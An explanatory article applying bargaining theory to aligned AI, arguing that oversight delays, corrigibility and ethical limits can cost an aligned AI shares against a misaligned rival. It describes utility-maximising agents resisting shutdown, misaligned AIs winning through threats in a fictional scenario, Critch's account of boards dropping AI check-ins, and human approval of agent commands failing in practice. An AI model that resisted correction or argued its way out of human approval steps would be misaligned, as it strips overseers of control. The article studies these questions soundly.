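# Bargaining disadvantages of human-aligned AI from oversight, corrigibility and ethical constraints

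## The bargaining situation and the argument that an aligned AI need not fall behind

A human-aligned AI has a bargaining disadvantage when the rules that keep it safe for humans also let an opponent get a better deal from it. AI safety researchers want advanced AI systems to accept human control and respect ethical limits. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties divide something they all want, and in most of its models the party with the better fallback gets more. If human control and ethical limits worsen an AI's fallback, a human-aligned AI may get less than an equally capable AI without those constraints.

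We don't know whether an AI aligned with humans would be at a disadvantage in bargaining, or how large the disadvantage would be. There is a serious argument that it need not fall behind at all, because it can copy whatever its rival does. Nobody has tested the full bargaining situation experimentally, so both sides rely on small mathematical models, thought experiments and tests of its individual parts.

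### Two AIs and 100 units

Suppose two AI systems have the same computing power and the same skill at planning, engineering and persuasion. Neither yet controls a pool of 100 units of resources. These could be land, energy, computing hardware or political influence, as long as they can be divided finely and both systems want more of them. The systems can agree on a split or fight. A fight would destroy 40 units, and because they are equally strong, each would have an even chance of taking the remaining 60. Fighting is therefore worth 30 units to each on average, and both do better under any agreement that gives each more than 30.

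One of the two systems is the aligned AI, which tries to do what its human principals want and accepts their oversight. The principals are the people or institutions it bargains for, such as a government or an alliance of governments. Human oversight means that humans monitor, approve or veto what an AI does. The other system is the misaligned rival, an AI of comparable power that pursues goals humans do not share, without human oversight or ethical constraints.

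In the study of negotiation, a party's share is the fraction of the contested resources or influence that it secures in the deal. A commitment is a promise or threat that its maker has made impossible to abandon, or at least impossible to abandon without loss. A threat is a declared intention to harm the other party unless it concedes, where carrying it out would also harm the threatener. A mandate is a set of terms approved in advance, within which a negotiator may settle without seeking further approval.

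So far the aligned AI resembles an ambassador or a union's lawyer, who also bargains for someone else under instructions. But a government can only recall its ambassador, while the principals of an aligned AI are supposed to be able to rewrite it as well.

### Corrigibility

The usual name for an AI's acceptance of such control is corrigibility: a disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its principals and not to deceive or manipulate them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition on which later work draws. An agent is corrigible, on their account, if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these four:

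1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. It may therefore create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

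The definition is still in use. In a workshop paper on machine ethics, Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 requirements, the first of which is still that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button.

None of this follows from intelligence alone. An agent that maximises some utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) will usually score better if it goes on maximising that same function, so it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change it. Soares and colleagues studied a small version of this problem with a shutdown button, in which the designers choose how much the agent values shutting down after a press. If they set the value too low, the agent will accept some loss to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers, and if they set it too high, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues could balance the two in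 a simple case, but they found no design that met all their requirements and called the problem wide open. The same incentive would arise in a negotiation, where an AI that cared only about securing a good share would have a reason to stop its principals from pulling out of a deal it liked.

The definition of corrigibility bans deceiving the programmers but does not mention opponents, so an AI could be fully corrigible and still lie to its rival. Honesty towards the rival is a separate, ethical constraint. Under the fourth requirement, a corrigible AI whose constraints put it at a disadvantage in bargaining may not build an unconstrained agent to negotiate in its place.

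### What happens without a deal

The split depends most on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. Economists write it as a pair of payoffs, d1 for party 1 and d2 for party 2. In the fight described above, both are 30.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for any given set of possible agreements and disagreement point. The best known comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs, d1 and d2 (lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions*, 2026). If party 1 gets x1 units and party 2 gets x2, that product is (x1 − d1) × (x2 − d2).

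When the parties divide exactly 100 units and each values every unit equally, the answer takes two steps. Whatever x1 is, the two gains add up to 100 − d1 − d2, because x1 and x2 together make 100. And two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So each party gets its own disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus that agreement creates, which for party 1 comes to

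(100 + d1 − d2) / 2.

With both fallbacks at 30, this gives 50 each.

Party 1's share of the deal falls by half a unit for every unit that its own fallback falls or its opponent's rises. The split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, so a more destructive conflict shifts it only if it hurts one side more than the other. If the fight destroyed 80 units instead of 40, each side could expect only 10 from it, and the split would still be 50:50.

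This situation can arise without violence. Suppose the 100 units are sites for solar power stations in orbit, and that without an agreement each AI builds where it can. They get in each other's way and 20 sites go to waste, which leaves 40 for each. A deal yields a surplus of 20, which they split equally, so each gets 50. Now suppose that the aligned AI's principals let it build without an agreement only on sites that human inspectors have certified, and that the inspectors can manage 20 sites. The aligned AI's fallback drops from 40 to 20, and its share in the deal drops to (100 + 20 − 40) / 2 = 40. If the rival would also occupy the 20 sites that the aligned AI leaves empty, the rival's fallback rises to 60 and the aligned AI gets only 30.

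In this example, the inspection rule never applies once the parties agree. The principals still lose 10 or 20 sites, solely because of what the rule would have done if the parties had not agreed. So a constraint can leave principals worse off even if it never operates, and someone who checked only how well the AI performs under the final agreement would miss the loss.

The formula is a benchmark, and actual bargaining can break down or settle elsewhere. Nash derived his solution from conditions that a reasonable division ought to meet, among them that the parties leave no gains unused and that parties in identical positions get the same. But the result does not depend on Nash's particular rule. *Bargaining Solutions* also presents another popular rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the parties divide a fixed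 number of equally valued units, this rule leads to the same split as Nash's.

The result depends more on the assumption that each side values every unit equally. A risk-averse party values its first units much more than its last, and the Nash solution gives it less. If both fallbacks are zero and party 1's satisfaction grows with the square root of its units, while party 2's grows in proportion to its units, party 1 gets a third of the total instead of half.

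### The symmetry argument

The argument for parity is that two equally capable AIs start with equal fallbacks, which lead to an equal split unless some asymmetry disturbs it. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a more general result of this kind in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*.

In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a share that is never negative, and the shares add up to one. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance, such as which resources will turn out to be valuable. The game is symmetric if it doesn't matter who takes which action, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Players can form coalitions and coordinate their choices.

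Taylor's main theorem covers a coalition that holds at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. For any strategy the other players follow, the coalition has a strategy that secures it at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. In the proof for k = 100, the rival coalition holds 1% of the players and follows some strategy. The other 99% divide into 99 groups, each the size of the rival, and every group independently follows the rival's strategy. The game treats all hundred groups, including the rival, alike, so they all expect the same share, and the rival can expect at most one hundredth of the total. For k = 2, a single group faces a rival of its own size and secures half, as in the case of the two AIs with 100 units between them.

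The argument requires coordination only within each group, and no more of it than the rival already has, so the large side need not be better organised than the small one. The large side also does not have to predict the future well, because it shares whatever luck the rival has.

The result is also modest. In the discussion under the post, Taylor agreed with a commenter that the theorem gives a majority only its proportional share. The same commenter pointed out that the result is tight, because in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half. A minority coalition has no comparable protection. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which everyone who matches the majority's choice splits the whole prize. A majority coalition picks its choice at random and keeps it secret, so outsiders have to guess and get almost nothing if there are enough options.

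Taylor identified the main practical difficulty, which is that copying a strategy requires knowing something about it, and good strategies depend on circumstances. A plan to seize the nearest mine is of no use to someone who lives near a different one. The large side therefore has to copy the rival's way of turning its situation into a plan, and she called it an open question how to infer that from the rival's behaviour.

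The proof also raises a difficulty for an AI under oversight, because it has each human group follow the rival's strategy, so each group must be allowed to take every action in that strategy. If the rival can bluff and the aligned AI can't, or if the rival acts within the hour while the aligned AI must wait for approval, the groups are no longer following the same strategy and the proof doesn't establish what shares they get. The proof depends equally on the condition that shares always add up to one. This rules out a fight that destroys 40 of the 100 units, as well as a threat to start one. Taylor's theorem therefore supports an equal split between equal and equally free competitors for a fixed prize. The Nash formula covers the case where breakdown is costly and the two sides are not equally free.

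### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019), who also works on AI alignment, asks whether something like Taylor's argument holds in the real world, outside the model. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, and asks whether humans can expect to determine 99% of what eventually happens. They can if, whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The name refers to an old proof about board games, in which one supposes that the second player has a winning strategy and then lets the first player use it.

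Humans need flexible influence, which they can hold now and decide how to use later, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can start on that goal at once. Humans can copy how it accumulates resources without committing to a goal of their own. This requirement is somewhat stricter than it first seems, because any plan or deal that permanently fixes how the resources are used would count against humans even if it gave them plenty of resources.

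Christiano gives several reasons to find the assumption plausible. He thinks that long-term outcomes depend on which outcomes are possible and on how much weight different preferences carry. Present decisions hardly affect what is possible, because that mostly depends on distant stars, and because human choices move the start of space colonisation by decades while astronomical events take millions of millennia. So people can mainly change the relative weight of preferences, or whether humanity goes extinct. Preferences get much of their weight from the resources behind them, and gathering resources is about as easy to copy as anything could be, since an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and put the money into a different account.

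Some strategies are still hard to copy. A group can favour people who share its values, but another group can match this only if its own values are at least as common, so a minority cannot copy it from a majority. A parliament with obscure rules might also allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and have no equivalent for any other. Christiano expects groups of agents to end up near efficient outcomes, where no change would suit everybody, but he notes that this is not obvious and that bargaining failures are a reason to doubt it. He admits that he has no clean argument, and he treats strategy-stealing as a reasonable default while looking for ways it could fail.

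### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano lists eleven. The last column of the table below shows whether each arises from safety constraints on the AI, from what humans value, or from neither. Christiano does not classify them this way himself.

| Possible failure | How it would work | Christiano's view | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Developers can build capable AIs but cannot give them human goals | The most important failure | Neither |
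| Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from earlier ones | Little worry; present values arose the same way | Neither |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions work better with some goals than with others, for example with short-term metrics | Real, but smaller than AI alignment | Neither |
| Human fragility | A rival can endanger the people whom the aligned AI has to keep alive | Extreme protection is workable and almost certainly unnecessary | Safety constraints and human values |
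| Persuasion as fragility | Anyone who changes what the humans want also changes what their AI does | Isolation would help, but people may refuse it | Safety constraints |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies win people over more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility, since it matters before powerful AI exists | Neither |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A small minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split | No strong view; could be a big deal | Human values |
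| Recklessness | An agent that does not mind catastrophe can use strategies that others must avoid | Not a big deal overall, though he could be wrong | Human values |
| Short-term unity and coordination | Agents with explicit, easily stated values form efficient coalitions and humans do not | Probably manageable, for example with lotteries or shared governance | Neither |
| Simulations | Part of a civilisation's influence may run through simulations of it | Strange, but with no obvious effect on the argument | Neither |
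| Other preferences | Humans also spend on the present and have scruples about how they gain resources | A one-time loss, probably small; he is not confident | Human values |

This section sets aside the six entries marked "neither". The largest, the failure to align AI at all, does not arise in this case, which starts from an AI that tries to do what its principals want. The others concern how values spread, change or combine, and would be problems for humans whatever rules their AI followed.

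Human fragility matters to an aligned AI for two reasons. People value staying alive, and an AI that takes direction from people also needs them as a source of instructions. Christiano argues that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only while the human is there to ask. People's vulnerability to persuasion is a problem only because the AI depends on their instructions. An AI that pursued a fixed goal and listened to nobody would not have this problem, but it would not be corrigible either.

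Christiano's list has no entry for an AI that must wait for human approval before it acts, or for one whose principals can cancel its promises. A refusal to lie would presumably fall under "other preferences", where he mentions scruples about how one acquires resources and says that an agent without them could pull ahead. He thinks strategy-stealing probably does fail if the scruples are strong, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous.

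He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were, and then examine the possible failures one at a time. He values the assumption partly because it lowers the target for alignment research. Developers would only need to build an AI that lets humans keep up in the competition for influence and decide the rest later, rather than one that understands everything humans care about.

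That verdict assumes that humans hold 99% of the resources, and it is considerably weaker when the sides are equal. In the 99% case, if the unaligned AI devotes everything it has to the long-run future while humans devote a tenth, Christiano would not be surprised to see the AI end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Humans would still have about 90%. If each side instead starts with 50 units, and influence is proportional to what each spends on it, humans put in 5 units against the AI's 50 and end up with about 9% of the influence. Spending only a tenth therefore reduces the humans' share by eight or nine percentage points when they are the large majority, but by about 41 when the sides are equal. Christiano also thinks a large coalition would in practice stop the minority rather than copy it, an option that an equal party lacks.

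### Lower capability, weaker position or willing sacrifice

An aligned AI can end up with a smaller share for largely unrelated reasons, which discussions of AI competition often conflate. The example of the orbital power stations helps to distinguish them. In each of the following versions, the aligned AI gets 40 sites and the rival gets 60.

In one version the aligned AI is less capable. Because its developers spent part of their time and hardware on making it safe, it builds more slowly than the rival and could fill only 20 sites on its own before the rest were lost. This is mainly what AI safety researchers mean by an alignment tax. More computing power or better engineering would make up the difference.

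In another version, the aligned AI is just as capable as the rival but has a worse bargaining position. It could fill 40 sites, but the inspection rule limits it to 20 if there is no deal. The Nash formula gives the same result as before because it depends only on the fallbacks, not the reasons for them. The remedy is different, because making this AI more capable would not help while the inspectors are the bottleneck. Its principals would have to change the rule, hire more inspectors, or make up for the lost fallback in some other way. What follows is about this kind of loss, which occurs even at equal capability.

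In the last version, the AI could have had 50 sites, but its principals settled for 40 because they thought it right. They may believe, for instance, that the rival's interests deserve some weight. By their own standards, they have no loss to repair. Much of the present-day spending in Christiano's example is similar. People who spend nine tenths of their resources on living well today have less influence over the far future, and some of them would make the same choice again knowing this.

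Ethics can appear in either of the last two versions, which makes them the easiest to confuse. A principal who gives up sites out of fairness wants the resulting outcome, while one who forbids threats doesn't necessarily want the rival to have more. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the principals would accept the larger share if the rival offered it freely and nobody came to harm. If they would, the shortfall is a bargaining loss, even if the rule behind it is honourable.

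*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a fictional negotiation between two misaligned AIs, which have large stocks of conventional and biological weapons, and Elara-3, an aligned AI that works for the United States. Elara-3's side is stronger and would probably win a war, but it settles for 25% of space and the misaligned AIs take the other 75%. The misaligned AIs know that Elara-3 is averse to the death and destruction a war would bring, and that it would rather take a small share than risk losing everything.

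Elara-3's side got that result because it had the worse fallback, not because it lacked capability or was being generous. The humans would gladly have kept more. If the two misaligned AIs are treated as a single party, the Nash formula implies that a side with a share of 25 values a breakdown at 50 units less than its opponents do. The figure is an assumption of the scenario, so it is not evidence of how large such a loss would be. But the scenario shows that the more powerful side can still have the worse fallback if it counts the harm a breakdown would do to people and the other side does not.

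## How waiting for human approval changes the split

The Nash formula does not include time. It gives two AIs with equal fallbacks 50 units each, even if one answers an offer within the hour and the other waits overnight for human approval. Economists began studying bargaining as a timed exchange of offers in the late 1960s, and *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) presents such theories as one of two developments in the field during the 1980s. In these models, a slow negotiator can lose most of the prize to a fast one. Whether it does depends on which of its answers are slow and how much each side loses by waiting.

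### Rubinstein's model of alternating offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one, and they take turns, with no deadline, until one accepts. Each player values a share less the later it arrives. The discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which a delay multiplies the value of a share. If the factor is 0.9, then 50 units after the delay are worth 45 now.

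Human approval enters the model through the time each side needs to make a counteroffer after rejecting an offer. The aligned AI, party 1, needs time T1, which includes the hours its principals spend reading and approving the new terms. The rival, party 2, needs time T2. Either side can accept an offer immediately. The aligned AI's discount factor over T1 is d1, and the rival's over T2 is d2.

Let x be what the aligned AI keeps when it makes the offer, and y what the rival keeps when the rival makes the offer.

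1. Suppose the aligned AI is proposing. A rival that refuses must wait T2 before it can propose and collect y, which is worth d2·y now. The aligned AI therefore offers exactly that much and no more, so 1 − x = d2·y.
2. Suppose the rival is proposing. An aligned AI that refuses must wait T1 before it can collect x, which is worth d1·x now. So 1 − y = d1·x.
3. The second equation gives y = 1 − d1·x. Putting this into the first gives x = 1 − d2·(1 − d1·x), and therefore

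x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

This is Rubinstein's formula for the share of the player who makes the first offer. The other side accepts immediately, so nobody waits. As with the inspection rule for solar power stations, the aligned AI does worse because of something that would have happened only without a deal.

The derivation assumes that each side makes the same demand every time. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof, due to Shaked and Sutton, that no other outcome is possible if neither player believes threats the other would not want to carry out. Let m be the least the aligned AI could get in any such outcome when it proposes, and M the most the rival could get when it proposes. The rival accepts anything above d2·M, so m is at least 1 − d2·M. The aligned AI can always refuse and wait for m, so M is at most 1 − d1·m. Together, these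 bounds imply that m is at least x in the formula. Swapping "least" and "most" in the same steps shows that the aligned AI can't get more than x.

### Nine hours against one

Suppose both sides discount at the same rate r per hour, so that d1 = e^(−r·T1) and d2 = e^(−r·T2). When the delays are short, 1 − d2 is close to r·T2, and 1 − d1·d2 is close to r·(T1 + T2). The rate cancels, and the aligned AI's share approaches

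T2 / (T1 + T2).

If the aligned AI needs nine hours and the rival needs one, the aligned AI gets about 10 of the 100 units. This approximation is good when the prize loses value at a moderate rate. At 1% an hour, for example, the exact formula gives the aligned AI 10.5 units if it makes the first offer and 9.6 if the rival does.

The reason is that the slower side loses more by refusing an offer. Suppose the rival offers an even split. If the aligned AI refused, it would delay its 50 units by nine hours and lose more than 4 of them. The rival would lose only half a unit by refusing the same split, so it can hold out for better terms. Its advantage ends when the aligned AI gets 10 units and the rival gets 90, because the aligned AI would then lose about as much from a nine-hour delay as the rival would from a one-hour delay.

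This is also why only the ratio of the delays matters when both are short:

| Aligned AI's reply time | Rival's reply time | Aligned AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 25% |
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 10% |
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10% |
| 9 hours | 1 minute | 0.2% |

The split stays the same if both sides become faster by the same factor. But people don't read faster when computers improve. If a rival cuts its reply time from an hour to a minute while the aligned AI's principals still take nine hours, the aligned AI's share drops from 10% to 0.2%. Faster hardware for the aligned AI would hardly help, since most of the nine hours is spent waiting for humans.

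### What the result depends on

The most fragile assumption is that the aligned AI can accept at once but must wait to make a counteroffer. This would be true if its principals had already said which terms it may accept but wanted to see any new proposal. But people who insist on approving counteroffers would probably insist on approving acceptances too. If both approvals take nine hours, refusing takes the aligned AI no longer than accepting. Its discount factor d1 is then effectively 1, and under the formula it gets the entire prize, provided the rival can still accept at once. Nobody should expect that in practice, but it shows that slowness weakens a negotiator only when refusing takes longer than accepting.

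The formula also requires that waiting reduce the prize's value or risk the talks failing. Otherwise, both discount factors are 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Even a small loss from waiting may not be enough to settle the split. In the 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues consider a dollar that can only be divided into whole cents. If both discount factors are equal and above 0.99, any division can be the outcome. So if a nine-hour delay reduces the prize's value by a billionth, the delay probably wouldn't decide who gets 90%.

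The split also depends on the form of the cost. Rubinstein also studied players who pay a fixed amount for each period of talks, however large their share. The player with the higher cost then gets nothing if the other makes the first offer, and only an amount equal to the other's cost if it makes the first offer itself. If every hour of talks costs each AI one unit in running expenses, a refusal costs the aligned AI nine units and the rival one, so the aligned AI gets at most one unit out of 100.

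Patience could offset an aligned AI's slowness. If the two sides discount at different rates, r1 and r2, the aligned AI's share approaches r2·T2 / (r1·T1 + r2·T2). An aligned AI that takes nine times as long as its rival but is also nine times as patient gets half. If, as Christiano believes, a few decades hardly matter to the long-run future, humans who cared mainly about that future would be patient negotiators. People who want a cure or a pension within their lifetimes are less patient. A misaligned rival with very long-run goals might also be extremely patient, unless it thought humans might discover it and shut it down.

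### Breakdown, outside options and deadlines

Even perfectly patient parties have a reason to settle if the talks might collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model where the parties settle because they are impatient with one where they settle because talks might break down. When the incentive to settle becomes very small, both models lead to the Nash solution, provided the disagreement point and each side's utility function are chosen to fit the model.

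Suppose the fight from the earlier example, worth 30 units to each side, could break out by accident, with the same small probability in every hour of talks. Both AIs can count on 30 units whatever happens, so delay endangers only the other 40. The aligned AI gets a tenth of those 40 because its refusals expose the talks to nine times as much risk as the rival's. It ends with 34 units and the rival with 66. Its slow approval procedure leaves it 16 units short of an even split, whereas the simple formula implied a loss of 40.

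If the danger instead comes from the refusals, reply times don't affect the split. An offended rival might walk away with the same probability after any refusal, whether the counteroffer takes a minute or a day. Both sides then face the same risk each time they refuse, so they split the 100 units evenly. Applying the 10% figure to a real negotiation therefore requires knowing whether the danger grows with time or with the number of refusals.

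An outside option is an alternative that a party can take by leaving the talks. Unlike a breakdown that neither side chooses, it affects the split only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. An aligned AI that expects 10 units from the talks gains nothing from an alternative worth 8. If the alternative is worth 30, the rival has to offer the AI 30 and keeps the other 70. The alternative is worth less, however, if the AI has to wait a long time for approval to take it.

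The result also depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it there. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues reports that when a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as on the telephone, there are several equilibria, and a "final offer" is credible in only some of them. Negotiations between AIs over a network may be closer to the telephone case.

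A deadline can make slowness a much bigger disadvantage. If the talks end at midnight, the rival can wait until less than nine hours remain and then make an offer. The aligned AI has no time to get a counteroffer approved, so it must accept or end up with its fallback, and the rival needs to offer only slightly more than that fallback. But the aligned AI could do the same to the rival by getting an offer approved beforehand and delivering it in the last hour, when the rival has no time to make a counteroffer.

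*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) finds that poor internal communication can even win an organisation concessions. It models talks with a deadline, in which a proposer and a respondent disagree over which of two actions to take. The paper also cites a study of more than 300 corporate mergers and acquisitions between 2010 and 2022. Over 40% took longer than expected, and about two thirds of those were more than three months late. Large human organisations therefore often make the other side wait, and the delay alone doesn't prove that they get worse terms.

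Laboratory tests only partly support the theory. In standard alternating-offer experiments, people have mostly ignored the discount factor. They usually propose an even split and sometimes reject lower offers. When experimenters made subjects wait weeks or a month for their money, the more patient side gained an advantage, but only if some payments were available immediately. An AI that calculates its best reply may behave more like Rubinstein's players than these subjects did, but a rival that expects to deal with an AI again may not.

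### Acting while approval is pending

In all these models, neither party can take any of the prize until they agree. A real rival might take part of it while the aligned AI waits for permission to object. Strategists call this a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other can undo only with great effort or loss.

Suppose the rival can build solar power stations on two of the 100 sites every hour. While the aligned AI waits nine hours for human approval, the rival occupies 18 sites. If they then divide the other 82 evenly, the rival has 59 and the aligned AI has 41. The aligned AI could try to expel the rival, but a fight is worth only 30 sites to it, so it does better to accept 41. If the value of fighting stays at 30, the rival can occupy up to 40 sites before the aligned AI would do better to fight.

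The absolute length of the delay matters a great deal here. If approval took nine minutes, the rival couldn't finish even one station before the aligned AI replied, although the rival might still reply nine times as fast. Faster approval therefore helps keep the rival from building stations before the aligned AI can respond, even if the rival speeds up its negotiating just as much, unless it also speeds up its building. Giving the aligned AI advance permission to occupy sites in response would offer similar protection.

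Armed forces already face this problem with missiles that arrive within seconds. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that about 30 countries had defensive weapons that could select and engage incoming targets themselves while a human supervised and could intervene. Waiting for a human to approve every shot would have taken too long. So states give up case-by-case approval when they expect the delay to be fatal.

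Whether the same pressure would decide a contest over territory or resources is conjecture, because a response within hours or days might be fast enough. Both Scharre and Horowitz have also warned that autonomous systems on opposing sides could escalate a conflict before their commanders could stop it. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a collapse and recovery of American share prices in about half an hour. This analogy from finance isn't evidence about war, but it suggests that removing human approval could increase the risk of the breakdown that both sides want to avoid.

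### Pressure to drop approval steps

Principals who see their AI losing because it waits for approval can stop making it wait, and a faster competitor can make this look worthwhile even when the check would otherwise be well worth keeping. In the example of nine hours against one, removing the wait would raise their AI's share from 10 units to 50. If the check prevents every bad deal, and a bad deal is worth nothing to the principals, they gain on average by dropping it as long as fewer than 80% of unapproved deals turn out bad.

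The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such a case in a debate about how a world with many AI systems could fail. He imagined a company whose AI chief executive regularly meets the board to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The board comes to see these meetings as bureaucracy that slows the company down, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Boards at other companies do the same. Each would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may also discourage them from making one. Critch's point was that human control could gradually disappear even if every AI obeyed its board throughout.

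Christiano replied that an AI like this is plainly misaligned, since alignment research has failed at its central task if an AI drifts away from what the board wants whenever nobody is checking. He argued that an aligned chief executive could automate the company, invest as efficiently as its competitors and still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked for them. He thought preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even in the long run. Critch disagreed about the early period, when he thought companies or AIs that seek only power might quickly outcompete the rest.

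Critch and Christiano also pictured the check-ins differently. Another commenter suggested that if a single team could do the checking in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned at the start, as Critch believed. If the checks took a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description was more accurate. This distinction matters in bargaining because an AI that makes good decisions without being watched needs approval mainly as insurance. Its principals can shorten the procedure at little risk, which they can't safely do if the AI makes good decisions only because somebody checks them.

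One participant argued that governments could stop the race. A few leading powers have a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that an unregulated race might kill them too. These powers could then impose a slowdown, and they could afford it. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would this century gradually give up control over their technology until humans went extinct.

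A slowdown of this kind works between parties that all have boards or citizens to protect. A misaligned rival has no approval steps to keep, so the aligned AI's principals can't offer to keep theirs in exchange. They would have to force the rival to wait or compensate it for waiting. Another commenter in the debate concluded, more bleakly, that to compete with unaligned AI already in use, aligned AI would have to be safe without losing any capability. The commenter suspected this was strictly impossible, which would leave a substantial head start for aligned AI as the only solution.

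### How people approve the actions of AI agents today

Software development already provides evidence of this pressure. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, used to ask by default for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users therefore couldn't give it a large task and walk away. The company also observed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some users turned off all the prompts, which the company considers unsafe in most situations.

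In auto mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself while automatic safeguards monitor its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure is hard to interpret alone, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic also reports that Teams and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). This may overstate the benefit, because productive teams may have been quicker to adopt the new mode, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting it.

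The website Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Approval of this kind takes time but adds little safety. The figures don't include how long people took to approve a command, so we can't use them for the reply times in Rubinstein's formula. The stakes were also much lower than in a negotiation over a large share of the world's resources, where principals would presumably read more carefully.

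The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed and 3% of its requests to approve a single step. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single steps by reflex. A plan may also give them more to disagree with than a single command does. If the inference is right, principals who approve a mandate before the talks would have more real control than principals who approve every counteroffer, and their AI could answer offers within the hour.

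## Whether an AI that humans can overrule can make credible commitments

A mandate can speed up an AI's replies, and it can also remove a rival's reason to hold out for better terms if the principals have fixed theirs and can't change them in time. Schelling built a theory on this effect in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

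His main example is a buyer who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him and would like to pay $16,000. He can say that he won't go higher, but the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, and he would rather go without it. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

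With a penalty of only $2,000, the buyer would still agree to any price up to $18,000. For him to refuse to go above $16,000, the penalty has to exceed the $4,000 he gains by buying at that price. *Commitment Tactics* (2009), a chapter on bargaining theory, deals with partial commitments of this kind, which a party can revoke at a cost. So a commitment needn't be absolute, as long as the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain from the deal.

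A corrigible AI seems unable to use the tactic, because its principals can cancel anything it announces. Suppose it declares that it will fight rather than accept less than 60 of the 100 units, and the rival offers 45. A fight is worth only 30 to the principals, so they tell their AI to accept, and a rival that foresees this will ignore the declaration. The AI can't get around this by building a device that would start the fight regardless, because its principals could then no longer stop the fight. Schelling noted that any visible loophole makes a threat less credible, and corrigibility is a loophole that the rival would probably know about.

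### What a revocable promise is worth

Promises matter when one side has to deliver first and the other could then cheat. Suppose the rival stops building on disputed orbital sites today, and the aligned AI promises it 30 finished sites next year. By then the rival will have done its part, and the principals may prefer to keep the sites. If the rival sees a 0.7 probability that they will deliver, it values the promise at 0.7 × 30 = 21 sites. For the promise to be worth 30 sites to the rival, the AI must offer 30 / 0.7, or about 43.

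| Probability of delivery, in the rival's view | Sites the AI must promise to be worth 30 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 100 |

The extra 13 sites are a loss only for principals who are more reliable than the rival thinks. If they would always have delivered, they give up 43 sites for something a trusted party could have got for 30. If they really do cancel three times in ten, they hand over 43 sites only in the other seven cases. That averages 30 across all ten, no more than a fully reliable party would give up.

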